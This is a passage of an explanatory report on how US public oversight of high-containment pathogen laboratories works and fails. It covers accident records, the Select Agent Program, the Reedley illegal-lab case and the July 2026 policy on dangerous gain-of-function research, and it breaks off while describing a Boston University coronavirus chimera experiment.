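# Public oversight of dangerous research laboratories: how it works and how it fails

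## What can go wrong in a high-containment laboratory, and who is supposed to watch

People in high-containment laboratories work with microbes that cause serious or fatal disease, often when inhaled. Some of these laboratories diagnose infections for hospitals and health departments. Others develop vaccines or do basic research, and a small part of that research alters a pathogen in ways that could make it more dangerous. An accident could also harm people outside the building, most of whom know nothing about the work. Public oversight means that somebody other than the scientists and their employer can find out what the laboratory does, stop the work if necessary, and learn when something goes wrong. In the United States, several bodies each do only part of this oversight.

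### The four biosafety levels

Laboratories grade their precautions on a scale of biosafety levels (BSL) from 1 to 4. The American version comes from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a joint manual of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public-health agency. Each level keeps the precautions of the one below and adds more. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, reproduces the manual's descriptions, which come down to this:

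| Level | Agents | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood microbes that do not usually make healthy adults ill | Open benches, standard good practice |
| BSL-2 | Microbes that cause human disease and pose a moderate hazard | Restricted access during work; safety cabinets for anything that may splash or form an aerosol |
| BSL-3 | Microbes that may cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | Special engineering and building design |
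| BSL-4 | Exotic, frequently fatal microbes that spread by aerosol and have no vaccine or treatment | The strictest training and control of entry |

A high-containment laboratory is one that operates at biosafety level 3 or 4 (BSL-3 or BSL-4). According to the Congressional Research Service, 187 entities with BSL-3 laboratories and eight with BSL-4 laboratories were on the federal register in 2022 as holders of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as severe threats. One entity can be a whole university with many laboratory rooms, and a BSL-3 laboratory that holds no select agents does not have to be on this register.

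The institution chooses the biosafety level after consulting the lead scientist and weighing the organism and the planned experiments. The manual is guidance. In *Strengthening Biosafety and Biosecurity Standards*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Parker (2023), a former commander of the US Army's infectious-disease institute, stressed that compliance with it is voluntary, although a funder may make compliance a condition of funding. Outsiders also can't infer much from the level about what happens inside a laboratory. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* points out that BSL-3 includes both small hospital laboratories running routine diagnostic tests and large research laboratories that experiment on wild animals.

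### Biosafety and biosecurity

Biosafety means preventing accidents that could expose workers, the public or the environment to a pathogen. Biosecurity means preventing theft and misuse, chiefly by limiting who has access to pathogens and to sensitive information about them. Many measures, such as locked freezers and accurate inventories, serve both purposes.

American law grew out of the second concern. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, traces it to a case in which someone unlawfully obtained plague bacteria by mail order. According to Parker, prosecutors could charge that person only with mail fraud. Congress ordered controls on transfers of dangerous agents in 1996 and extended them to possession and use after the anthrax letters of 2001. Britain began regulating pathogen laboratories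 after a smallpox outbreak in 1978, and Canada set up its agency partly in response to SARS, so regulators in both countries start from safety. The difference still matters because the American programme covers only several dozen listed agents, so a laboratory can work on West Nile virus in high containment without coming under it.

### How harm leaves the building

In the most often documented kind of escape, a worker is infected in the laboratory and goes home. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) lists three research laboratories, in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, from which the SARS virus escaped in 2003 and 2004. The Singapore and Taiwan escapes led to one case each. The Beijing escape led to 11 cases and exposed 747 people.

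Containment can also fail without an infected worker. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus leaked from old, damaged drains at Pirbright in England and contaminated nearby farms. In 2019, a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease people normally get from livestock.

A third route is the post. Laboratories often "inactivate" a pathogen, destroying its ability to do harm while keeping the features useful for study, and then send it to colleagues who handle it as harmless. If the inactivation was incomplete, the recipients get a live pathogen and have no reason to take precautions. According to GAO, a US military laboratory sent live anthrax bacteria to nearly 200 other laboratories in this way over 12 years. A private company also repeatedly sent a toxic form of the poison ricin to a federal training centre. The agencies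 concerned said nobody fell seriously ill in either case.

Theft is the rarest of the four in the official record. Judicial Watch, a conservative group that obtains government documents through records requests, has published figures showing no thefts and eight losses of select agents in 2018. A loss is a failure to account for material. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) found no sign of crime in any of the eight. Losses still deserve attention because a theft that nobody witnessed would first show up as a gap in the inventory.

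### How many accidents are known

Nobody keeps a complete count of laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes. The usual starting point is a review by Blacksell and colleagues in *Lancet Microbe*. They searched the medical database PubMed for papers from January 2000 to September 2021, using terms such as "laboratory-acquired infection" and "pathogen escape", and added reports from the American biosafety association's infection database, the outbreak-alert service ProMED and a Belgian biosafety site. The search covered English, Chinese and German. Two authors searched separately and checked each other's work, and a third validated the data. The review excluded reports with too little detail and reports of workers who were exposed but did not fall ill.

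Of 164 reports, the review kept 94 on infections, which described 309 infected people and eight deaths. Three people died of meningococcus, two of plague, and one each of Salmonella, Ebola and the prion that causes mad cow disease. The review attributed 69 per cent of infections to procedural error, a broad category that ranges from poor training to sniffing a culture dish. It separately counted 16 escapes, 12 of which got beyond the laboratory's outer barrier.

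Most of the infections had little to do with the laboratories people worry about. Half were caused by a single type of Salmonella, and 109 of those came from one American outbreak among students in teaching laboratories, staff in clinical laboratories and some of their families. Only three of the 309 infections involved pathogens in the highest risk group. By contrast, 12 of the 16 escapes involved the second-highest group, which includes anthrax and SARS. The 309 infections exclude the 10,528 people in Lanzhou because the tables count those cases as the result of one escape.

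The true numbers are probably higher. No worldwide rule requires anyone to report laboratory infections, so the review could find only what somebody chose to publish, and people are more likely to write up a death or an unusual infection than a mild one. When a disease is already spreading locally, a doctor may be unable to tell whether a technician caught it at work. The record is also patchy, as 85 journal reports yielded 143 infections while nine online reports yielded 166. Blacksell and colleagues concede that their data may be only "the tip of the iceberg". The review cannot give an accident rate because it has no figure for how many people work with pathogens or for how long. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections, which probably reflects differences in reporting more than differences in carelessness.

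*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) counted 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, compared with the earlier count of 309. Three extra years may explain part of the increase, but a different search probably explains a good deal of it too. *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025* (Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, 2026) has the longest series, with 1,126 incidents, including exposures and releases as well as infections. It recorded 81 deaths and 148 outbreaks of five or more cases.

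In that last study, deaths tracked the virulence of the microbe, while outbreaks depended more on how people ran the laboratory. Failed inactivation stood out as a predictor of both. CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths*, a news report from an infectious-disease centre in Minnesota, puts the odds of a death at about 148 times those after a needlestick injury. The data include only 81 deaths, so the exact multiple is unreliable, but the direction is plausible. That is awkward for the regulator, because GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that the total number of incomplete inactivations between 2003 and 2015 was unknown.

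Official reports show that mishaps are far more common than the journals suggest. In 2018 alone, the federal programme for select agents received 193 reports of releases, according to figures that Judicial Watch published, and 127 of them came from places not registered with the programme. The programme counts a worker's exposure as a release even if no illness follows, so these figures do not mean that published reviews miss hundreds of infections a year.

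The same programme states that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died, and no member of the public has reportedly fallen ill, through work with select agents in the laboratories it regulates. Blacksell and colleagues nevertheless found two fatal plague infections in American laboratories between 2000 and 2021, and the plague bacterium is a select agent. Both statements can be true if those deaths fell outside the programme's terms, for instance because the strain was weakened and therefore exempt from the rules. Someone who read only the programme's statement would not know about the deaths.

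### Who is supposed to watch

The first overseer is the institutional biosafety committee, which reviews its own institution's work with modified genetic material and often other biological hazards. NIH requires that review at any institution where it funds such genetic work. The second overseer is the funder, usually a government agency. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), the health department's agencies assess the pathogen, the experiment and the proposed precautions before they fund the work, and they can refuse the money.

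The Federal Select Agent Program is the only one of these overseers that is a regulator in the ordinary sense. CDC and the agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run it. It registers and inspects everyone who holds select agents, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. The program counted 230 registered entities, 8,902 approved individuals and 196 inspections in its annual report for 2024.

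Inspectors general are independent auditors and investigators inside government departments. They examine the regulator as well as the laboratories. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Historical Program Reviews & Reports* includes an audit that found CDC had generally met its inspection goals but could strengthen its oversight. The health and agriculture inspectors general also run confidential hotlines where anyone can report a problem with select agents. The agriculture hotline received one report in 2024.

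GAO does similar work from outside the departments, on behalf of Congress, but it can only recommend changes. By December 2025, according to GAO, agencies had carried out all but nine of the 58 recommendations it had made on pathogen research over a decade. Congress writes the laws, approves the funding and holds hearings. It also receives a yearly report, such as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2021), covering every reported theft, loss and release.

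That document became public because Judicial Watch requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Journalists, campaigners and neighbours have no power to inspect a laboratory, but they can request records, compare them with officials' public statements, and complain publicly.

### Five elements of oversight

GAO judges an overseer by five elements, which it first used for nuclear safety and for oil and gas, fields where accidents are rare but their effects can reach far. Before applying them to select agents it checked with officials, two professional societies and a panel of experts, who broadly agreed that they fitted. The test is qualitative and yields no score. These are the elements, each with an example from the GAO audit of 2017:

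- Independence: the overseer should be structurally separate from those it oversees. CDC and APHIS both own laboratories that their joint programme regulates. They had agreed on inspection duties meant to limit the conflict, yet APHIS inspected its own or other agriculture department laboratories at least three times.
- Ability to perform reviews: the overseer needs access and enough working knowledge to check compliance. The programme inspects a laboratory before registering it and before each renewal, and often comes back unannounced in between.
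- Technical expertise: it needs enough staff who understand what they are looking at. APHIS had given a security specialist the extra job of inspecting ventilation systems, which keep pathogens from reaching the outside air.
- Transparency: it should give key information to those whom the work most affects. The programme did not tell the public where registered laboratories were, or give details of their violations.
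- Enforcement authority: it must be able to make people comply. The programme can suspend or revoke a registration, and did so to ten laboratories between 2003 and 2016, only one of them federal.

GAO found shortcomings under all five headings. Agencies have since acted on most of its advice, so the details may be out of date. But the same two agencies still run the programme, and both owned registered laboratories when GAO examined it.

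Laboratories and governments resist transparency more openly than any other part of oversight, and some of their reasons are sound. A thief could use a list of who holds which agent and what weak points inspectors found, so Congress limited what the programme must release under the Freedom of Information Act. Some laboratories also complained to GAO that the press had described their work on vaccines and treatments as "bioterror" research. These concerns do not require withholding everything. The US nuclear regulator publishes its plants' locations and its inspection reports, though it withdrew some material after September 2001. The Galveston National Laboratory in Texas, which works with select agents, posts information about its research and incidents on its website.

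## Finding out which laboratories exist and which rules bind them

Nobody can inspect a laboratory or ask for its records without knowing that it exists, and the United States has no complete list. It has several sets of rules, written at different times for different purposes, and each identifies a different group of laboratories. A laboratory may be covered because it keeps a certain organism, uses a certain technique, receives money from a certain source or has employees. None of the rules applies simply because the work is dangerous. Congress has never passed a general law on laboratory safety, and the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes the select agent programme as only a partial exception.

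### What brings a laboratory under each set of rules

The Select Agent Regulations apply to anyone who possesses, uses or transfers an agent or toxin on the federal list. An applicant for registration tells the Federal Select Agent Program which agents it wants, who will handle them, what work those people will do and in which rooms. Once registered, it must normally renew its registration every three years. Hospital and diagnostic laboratories that find a listed agent in a sample do not have to register, but they must report it and account for the material. The regulations apply regardless of who funds the work, so they cover private companies as well as universities.

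The weakness of these rules is that they depend on a list, which held 68 agents and toxins in August 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The list includes anthrax, Ebola and a bacterium that wilts plants, but not HIV, the tuberculosis bacterium or the ordinary covid virus. It does include certain laboratory-made hybrids of the covid virus and the first SARS virus. The two departments must review the list at least every two years, but critics object that any list "assumes that we already know what to worry about". The first SARS virus, for example, is on the list now, but McCook reported in *Congress admits biosafety gaps* that GAO told a congressional hearing that laboratories working with SARS had no duty to report mishaps. The virus had by then escaped from three laboratories in Asia.

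The NIH Guidelines cover research with recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids, which means genetic material that scientists have recombined or made in the laboratory, and with organisms that contain it. Because coverage depends on the technique, a scientist who grows an unmodified virus falls outside the Guidelines, however deadly the virus is. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that an institution must follow the Guidelines for all research of this kind if NIH funds any of it. A university with one such grant must therefore apply them to its privately funded projects in the field as well, while a start-up with no NIH money can do the same experiments without a biosafety committee.

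Grant terms can make advice such as the federal biosafety manual binding on recipients, and a funder can withdraw the grant if a recipient does not comply. The newest terms come from the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. The policy bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could cause significant harm to society. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write the policy into their grants and contracts.

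Workplace law applies to pathogen laboratories as it does to other employers. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires private employers to protect staff from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure them, and a separate federal standard covers workers exposed to human blood. These rules are meant to protect workers rather than neighbours, and an employer does not have to tell the workplace regulator that it has opened a laboratory.

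The rules that bind a laboratory therefore depend on which organisms it holds, whether it modifies them, who funds both the institution and the project, and which country it is in. The table applies the rules to four imaginary laboratories. A subaward is part of a grant that the recipient passes to another institution.

| Laboratory | Select Agent Regulations | NIH Guidelines | Federal grant terms, including the July 2026 policy | US workplace law |
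|---|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory modifying a virus on an NIH grant | Only if the virus, or what it becomes, is on the list | Yes | Yes | Yes at a private university; at a state university it depends on the state |
| Private firm with an unlisted pathogen and no federal money | No | No, unless it volunteers | No; the policy only encourages equivalent oversight | Yes |
| Federal laboratory holding select agents | Yes: registration, inspection and FBI checks on staff | If it works with modified genetic material and its funding or its agency requires them | Yes, because the policy covers the government's own research | Yes, through its agency's safety programme |
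| Foreign laboratory on a subaward | No, though a US laboratory needs approval to import a listed agent from it | If NIH money pays for work with modified genetic material | Yes; no money for work in a "country of concern", and a risk assessment elsewhere | No; local law applies |

The private firm has the fewest duties. These would change if the firm accepted a federal research grant or if the government added its pathogen to the list, but not if the pathogen were ten times as lethal.

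### Nobody keeps the national count

The latest published count lists 230 registered select agent holders at the end of 2024. Universities made up 36 per cent, state and local government bodies 29 per cent, companies 17 per cent, federal bodies 13 per cent, and private non-profit organisations the rest. The Federal Select Agent Program had approved 181 of the holders to work at BSL-3 and eight to work at BSL-4. Companies accounted for only 16 of the BSL-3 holders and none of the BSL-4 holders.

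The number of registered entities has fallen in most years since 2015, and 105 entities withdrew over the decade. The number of high-containment laboratories in the country may not have fallen. To withdraw, an entity must prove that it has destroyed its select agents or transferred them to another registered holder, but it can keep its BSL-3 rooms and use them to work with unlisted agents. The federal count then no longer includes it.

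GAO has complained about this for almost two decades. At the hearing that McCook covered, it reported that the government did not know how many BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories there were, or where. None of the 12 agencies it surveyed had the job of tracking them all. In 2009 GAO found that no agency was responsible for overseeing the growth in laboratories or their combined risk, and called for a national strategy. It repeated the point in 2014, after CDC laboratories had exposed staff to anthrax and shipped bird flu. Safety and Health Magazine's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports GAO's finding that agencies had built laboratories to suit their own missions and whatever money Congress approved, without a national plan. GAO had also found in 2013 that there were no national standards for designing, building or running the laboratories.

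In 2023, GAO repeated its recommendation that a single federal entity evaluate high-containment laboratories across the whole government and assess their combined risk, including the risk from privately funded research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. GAO reported that nobody had carried out the recommendation as of December 2025.

The gap matters even if every known laboratory is well run. An agency that can judge whether its own new building is safe still cannot judge whether the country already has more such buildings than it needs, or whether the number of people working in them has grown faster than the supply of trained staff. The Congressional Research Service sets out the case made by defenders of the present system, who argue that existing policies give adequate oversight at a reasonable price, and that more rules would raise costs, slow innovation and perhaps drive research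 to more permissive countries. These are serious objections to a new licensing regime, but they have much less force against a register of names, addresses and containment levels, which would require little more of a compliant laboratory than filling in a form. Congress would probably have to legislate before any agency could require private companies to complete it.

### Reedley and Las Vegas

In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, near Fresno, noticed a garden hose improperly connected to a warehouse. The Fresno Chamber of Commerce recounts that the hose led officials to a hidden laboratory. It held thousands of vials of biological material, according to KFSN's *Man found guilty on 12 counts for running illegal biolab in Reedley* (2026). The CDC found at least 20 infectious agents there, including HIV and tuberculosis, and a freezer labelled "Ebola", though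 the label does not establish what was inside.

The man behind it was Jia Bei Zhu, a former executive of a Canadian company that got into trouble with that country's medical regulator in the early 2000s. According to *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, he then founded Universal Meditech in Fresno, imported faulty covid tests from China and sold more than a million of them for nearly $4 million, passing them off as American-made and federally authorised. His staff had previously sold phones, worked in supermarkets or looked after children. Some came through a public job-placement body that subsidises employers who take on unskilled workers.

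A customer suing the company saw the pathogens months before the code officer did, because a court ordered an inspection of the Fresno building in mid-2022. The people who inspected it found a room for live animals that was not sealed off from the rest of the building, and refrigerators with pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers. Zhu tried to escape the lawsuit by moving the business to Reedley and renaming it Prestige Biotech. When investigators from CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, met him in May 2023, he gave a false name and denied knowing anything about either company's past.

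In May 2026 a federal jury convicted Zhu on all 12 counts: nine of wire fraud or conspiracy to commit it, two of distributing adulterated and misbranded medical devices, and one of lying to the FDA. His partner, Zhaoyan Wang, whom prosecutors also charged, had fled to China. None of the counts concerned the pathogens, which still surprised Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, according to *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (Colón, 2026).

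The triggers described above probably explain much of it. Officials and reporters have named HIV, tuberculosis, malaria, chlamydia, *E. coli* and the covid virus among the finds, and none of these was on the select agent list. The NIH Guidelines bind only institutions with the relevant federal funding. Ebola would have required registration, but the only public evidence that it was present is a label. Prosecutors therefore had to rely on fraud and medical device law, and the city had to rely on its building code.

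It remains unclear how dangerous the place was. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, the FDA, CDC and FBI concluded that the animal room and the refrigerators were part of a failed attempt to manufacture covid tests, and that they posed no risk to humans. The first conclusion is plausible, since test makers need samples of pathogens. The second is hard to reconcile with CDC's own list of what was in the warehouse, given the soda containers and a workforce hired for its inexperience. The U.S. Attorney's Office did not explain in its announcement how the agencies reached the second conclusion.

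In 2026 investigators also found a suspected laboratory in Las Vegas. NTD's *Chinese National Tied to Suspected Las Vegas Biolab Found Guilty* (2026) links it to Zhu, but his role there was still unresolved at the verdict, and the 12 counts concerned only the test business.

The court has postponed Zhu's sentencing twice, from August to October and then to December. In late October his lawyers asked for a new trial. The court scheduled a hearing on that motion for 16 November and the sentencing for 14 December 2026, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). In August, pallets of illicit tests were still in the warehouse, and the hose still stuck out of the wall.

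California members of Congress, including Jim Costa and David Valadao, introduced a bill in 2025 to strengthen federal oversight of high-containment laboratories. A general duty to register laboratories would have given prosecutors a charge that fitted what the officer found, and the city a way to check whether the laboratory was legitimate, although it would not have made Zhu register.

Reedley is unusual in its scale, but unregistered holdings turn up regularly. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a summary on a training website, reports that select agents have been found in unregistered facilities at least 100 times since 2003. That is roughly five times a year, and it excludes unlisted organisms, which made up most of those that officials named at Reedley. A rule the government proposed in the Federal Register in January 2024 would require people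 to report such discoveries.

### Laboratories without federal money

Most private laboratories resemble Zhu's warehouse only in how the rules treat them. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that roughly a quarter of American research on human pathogens may take place in the private sector. Nobody knows how much of that research a federal reviewer would consider high-risk.

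In May 2025 an executive order directed the White House science office to develop a strategy for governing research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered. The July 2026 policy assigned the question to an interagency working group. In the meantime, the policy's requirements for private work depend on who is doing it.

An institution that receives any federal money for life sciences must check all its life-sciences research, including privately funded projects, against the policy's definitions. Each year it must report to its main federal funder any privately funded work that is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research. It does not have to stop that work, because the ban applies only to federal funds. Agencies will treat the reports as confidential business information where they think it appropriate, so the public may never see them.

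An institution that receives no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, the same phrase the government used in its 2024 policy. If it doesn't, that may count against it when it later applies for a federal grant or contract. This will worry a young company that hopes for government work, but hardly one funded by investors and customers. A firm can also avoid the annual report by declining federal money. The U.S. Government acknowledges in the policy's first footnote that stopping this research at every American institution would require a new statute.

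The policy comes closer than its predecessors to regulating danger itself, because it covers experiments according to what they could produce, whatever the organism, instead of relying on lists. But it applies only to laboratories that come under it through federal funding.

Artificial intelligence may add to the number of laboratories without oversight. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy institute GovAI, argues that most discussion of AI and biology has neglected accidents and concentrated on deliberate misuse. AI tools let more people attempt advanced biological work, and do it faster. Some of the newcomers will be hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories or new firms with no biosafety staff. GovAI calls them "gray zone" actors because they mean no harm, or have ambiguous intentions, but handle dangerous material at the edge of the normal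 rules or outside them. The mechanism is plausible, and the American rules already leave room for such laboratories, but no agency can tell whether their number is rising because none counts private laboratories.

Two of GovAI's proposals would cover laboratories that take no federal money. Under the first, insurers, investors and grant-makers would check biosafety standards before backing a company or project. Under the second, developers of AI models with high-risk biological abilities would ask users for proof of sound biosafety before granting access. GovAI also wants containment standards for "self-driving" laboratories, where automated systems run the experiments, with set conditions for halting work until someone has reviewed it. The access condition could work well for a start-up that needs the best model and wants to protect its reputation. It would do little about an operator like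 Zhu, who lied to federal investigators about his name, unless the developer verified the proof with someone other than the applicant.

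## Deciding whether an experiment may start

For most research on pathogens, permission to start is routine. The institution's biosafety committee checks the precautions, outside scientists judge the proposal's merit, and the funding agency decides whether to pay. Since 2014 the US government has tried to add another decision for the small class of experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, and it has rewritten the rules for that decision several times. In every version, the extra review has depended almost entirely on whether the researcher or the institution first describes the work as risky.

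### From the 2014 pause to the 2025 suspensions

The argument began with two studies published in 2012, in which scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people because their airways are similar to ours. In autumn 2014 the government paused funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS, more transmissible or more harmful. Separate rules from 2012 and 2014 dealt with "dual use" research, meaning work whose results could be used to cause harm, but they covered only certain experiments with 15 named agents and toxins.

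The health department issued a new review framework in December 2017. A proposal went to a panel at the department if it was likely to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". This meant a microbe that was already likely to spread out of control and cause serious illness and death, and that someone had made more transmissible or virulent. The panel weighed the risks against the benefits and considered whether the laboratory could do the work safely. Klotz and Koblentz, two members of an arms-control group's scientific panel, thought the framework's principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

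GAO found that, as of July 2025, NIH had referred only four projects to the panel in more than seven years. Three became acceptable for funding after parts of their plans were changed or removed, and the department did not fund the fourth. For two of the four, the panel recommended changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks, but concluded that no safer method could feasibly answer the same question.

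Such a small number could mean that these experiments are rare or that the filter missed them. NIH told GAO that it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the dual-use list, but a scientist can study a listed agent without making it more dangerous. Researchers also dropped some risky work before it reached the panel. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds much of the country's pathogen research, a committee decided which proposals needed the department's review. Researchers could then go to the panel, remove the part that had caused concern, or write a new proposal. There is no published count of the experiments that researchers withdrew or rewrote, so outsiders can't tell how well the filter worked. In 2023 GAO recommended that the department standardise the terms it used to pick out proposals,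 but by December 2025 the department had not done so.

In May 2024 the White House merged the dual-use rules and the 2017 framework into a single policy. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), an extract from a *Science* news report, the policy sends more studies to special review than before, but fewer than an earlier draft would have. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, gave the policy an A minus. He found it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted how little the public would learn about the risky projects.

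The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the president issued an executive order in which he called for a replacement and told agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research until new rules existed. On 7 May, in a notice titled *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH stopped accepting applications for such work and told existing grant holders to search their projects for anything that might qualify. A second notice in June, also titled *Implementation Update* (2025), announced terminations and suspensions. NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* report. NIH has since paused at least a few more.

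### How the July 2026 policy works

Under the replacement policy, research must meet two conditions to count as dangerous gain-of-function research. First, it must seek or achieve one of seven outcomes, or carry a substantial risk of achieving one. These include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, widening the range of hosts it can infect, making it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Second, the research must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". The U.S. government gives the example of a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

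Federal agencies may not fund research that meets both conditions. They may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the seven outcomes, but only after an outside body has reviewed it to make sure it will not become the forbidden kind.

Before applying for any federal life-sciences funding, the lead researcher must decide whether the proposal falls into either category and sign an attestation. If the researcher decides it might, the researcher and the institution write an initial analysis of risks and benefits and submit it with the proposal. Otherwise, the proposal goes through the ordinary channels.

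The institution must then vouch for the researcher's answer, even if it is "no." It must set up a review entity of at least five people with relevant scientific knowledge and no conflict of interest in the work under review. The policy encourages institutions to include local residents and members of the biosafety committee but does not require it. A designated official certifies that each application is accurate and truthful, and the institution attests that the researcher classified the work correctly. These assurances should make careless answers less common, although the institution also wants the grant, and the official may know little more about the experiment than the application contains.

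The funding agency checks the attestations on every proposal it is considering and looks for risky work that the researcher and institution did not flag. If it decides a proposal is potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, it asks for a full assessment of risks and benefits and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must set out changes to the experiment as well as safeguards such as restricted access and cybersecurity.

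The agency sends these papers to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. Its members are to come from fields ranging from molecular biology to law enforcement, and the body must name them and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It should normally make its recommendation within 90 days. In a declared health or agricultural emergency, or when the work is critical to national security, agency heads can ask for an answer within 30 days.

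NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has argued that funders will no longer be assessing their own work. This is mostly fair, because the final review panel under the 2017 framework belonged to the same department as NIH, whereas the new body serves every agency. But the agencies set up the new body, some of its members will be officials, and it only makes recommendations. The policy leaves open whether an agency may fund a project against the body's advice.

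The body may also audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. This optional audit is the main check on researchers who answer "no". At the maximum rate, each wrong answer has a one in four chance of being audited, and a researcher who gives four wrong answers in four proposals has about a 68 per cent chance of having at least one audited. The actual rate may be far lower, because every application for federal life-sciences money carries an attestation and the policy sets no minimum rate, budget or staffing for the audit. Auditors also may not recognise a false answer if the proposal leaves out the relevant experiment.

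After the work starts, researchers must keep checking their projects, and the institution must review any approved plan to reduce risks at least once a year. If the work turns out to be potentially dangerous gain-of-function research that nobody has reviewed, it should stop while the researcher and institution analyse it and tell the agency. If it may fall into the forbidden category, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose its funding.

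The duty to halt matters because biology is unpredictable, and before an experiment starts, reviewers can judge only what the researchers expect. The duty also puts a heavy burden on the person with the most to lose from stopping. A surprising result may be the laboratory's most valuable finding of the year, and at first the researchers may be the only people who know about it.

### Computer work and routine biosafety review

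Purely computational research is exempt from the prohibition unless it involves a foreign institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. A scientist may use software to design a new form of a biological agent, and review begins when someone proposes to make it. Under the policy, the White House science office will also convene a group to monitor developments where biology and artificial intelligence overlap, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

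This is a sensible boundary for accidents, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. It is less suited to misuse, because the policy's own definition of societal harm includes information hazards, meaning knowledge that someone could use to cause harm, and a computational study can produce such knowledge without anyone growing a microbe. Federal advisers had already considered the risk from programs that could find ways to make a pathogen spread faster, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2022).

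NIH is also proposing to widen the routine review that institutions do themselves. A draft policy published in August 2026 would replace the NIH Guidelines, which cover only modified genetic material, with rules that cover a broader range of research with biohazards and require stricter review for riskier work. The public could comment until 19 October, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, and the agency had not announced a final version by late November. If NIH adopts the draft, biosafety committees would review some experiments that researchers don't currently have to submit to them, but the committees would still belong to the institution that wants to do the work.

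### The review body and the guidance are overdue

The policy is dated 20 July 2026. Counting from that date, agencies had to establish the review body by 18 October and issue guidance to institutions by 17 November. The White House did not release the document until 28 July, and 虎嗅网 gives the deadline for the body as 26 October, 90 days after the release. Both deadlines given for the body have passed.

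A limited search in early December found no announcement of the body or its members, and no NIH guidance. Either may exist without much publicity. But in late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still listed the policy under future changes and advised institutions to watch for guidance. The agencies may believe they have more time, because another passage of the policy allows 180 days for guidance, until 16 January 2027.

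The delay prolongs the suspension of research. NIH explained in a notice to grant holders, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that the suspension would end once both the guidance and the review body were in place. Agencies could then process the paused projects under the new procedure. Until then, a researcher whose project NIH stopped in 2025 has no one to whom they can make the case that it is safe. Universities are also waiting for the guidance. COGR, an association of research universities, noted of the 2024 policy that institutions were especially eager for NIH's instructions because NIH funds most of the research concerned. Universities now have until mid-January to appoint their officials and set up their review entities, and they may have to do so without knowing how NIH interprets the definition.

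### When the answer is "no"

Both the 2017 framework and the July 2026 policy rely on researchers to refer their own experiments for review. The reviewers may be excellent, but they mostly see the experiments that researchers refer. Even honest researchers may fail to refer an experiment that needs review, because they thought about it differently from the people who wrote the rules or compared their new microbe with the wrong thing.

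A coronavirus experiment at Boston University shows how this can happen. In October 2022 scientists there posted a paper about a chimera, a virus that combines parts of different viruses. They had taken the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, from the omicron variant and put it onto an early strain of the covid virus. They wanted to know whether the spike explained why omicron caused milder disease. In mice modified to be vulnerable to covid, omicron killed none, the chimera killed 80 per cent and the early strain killed all.

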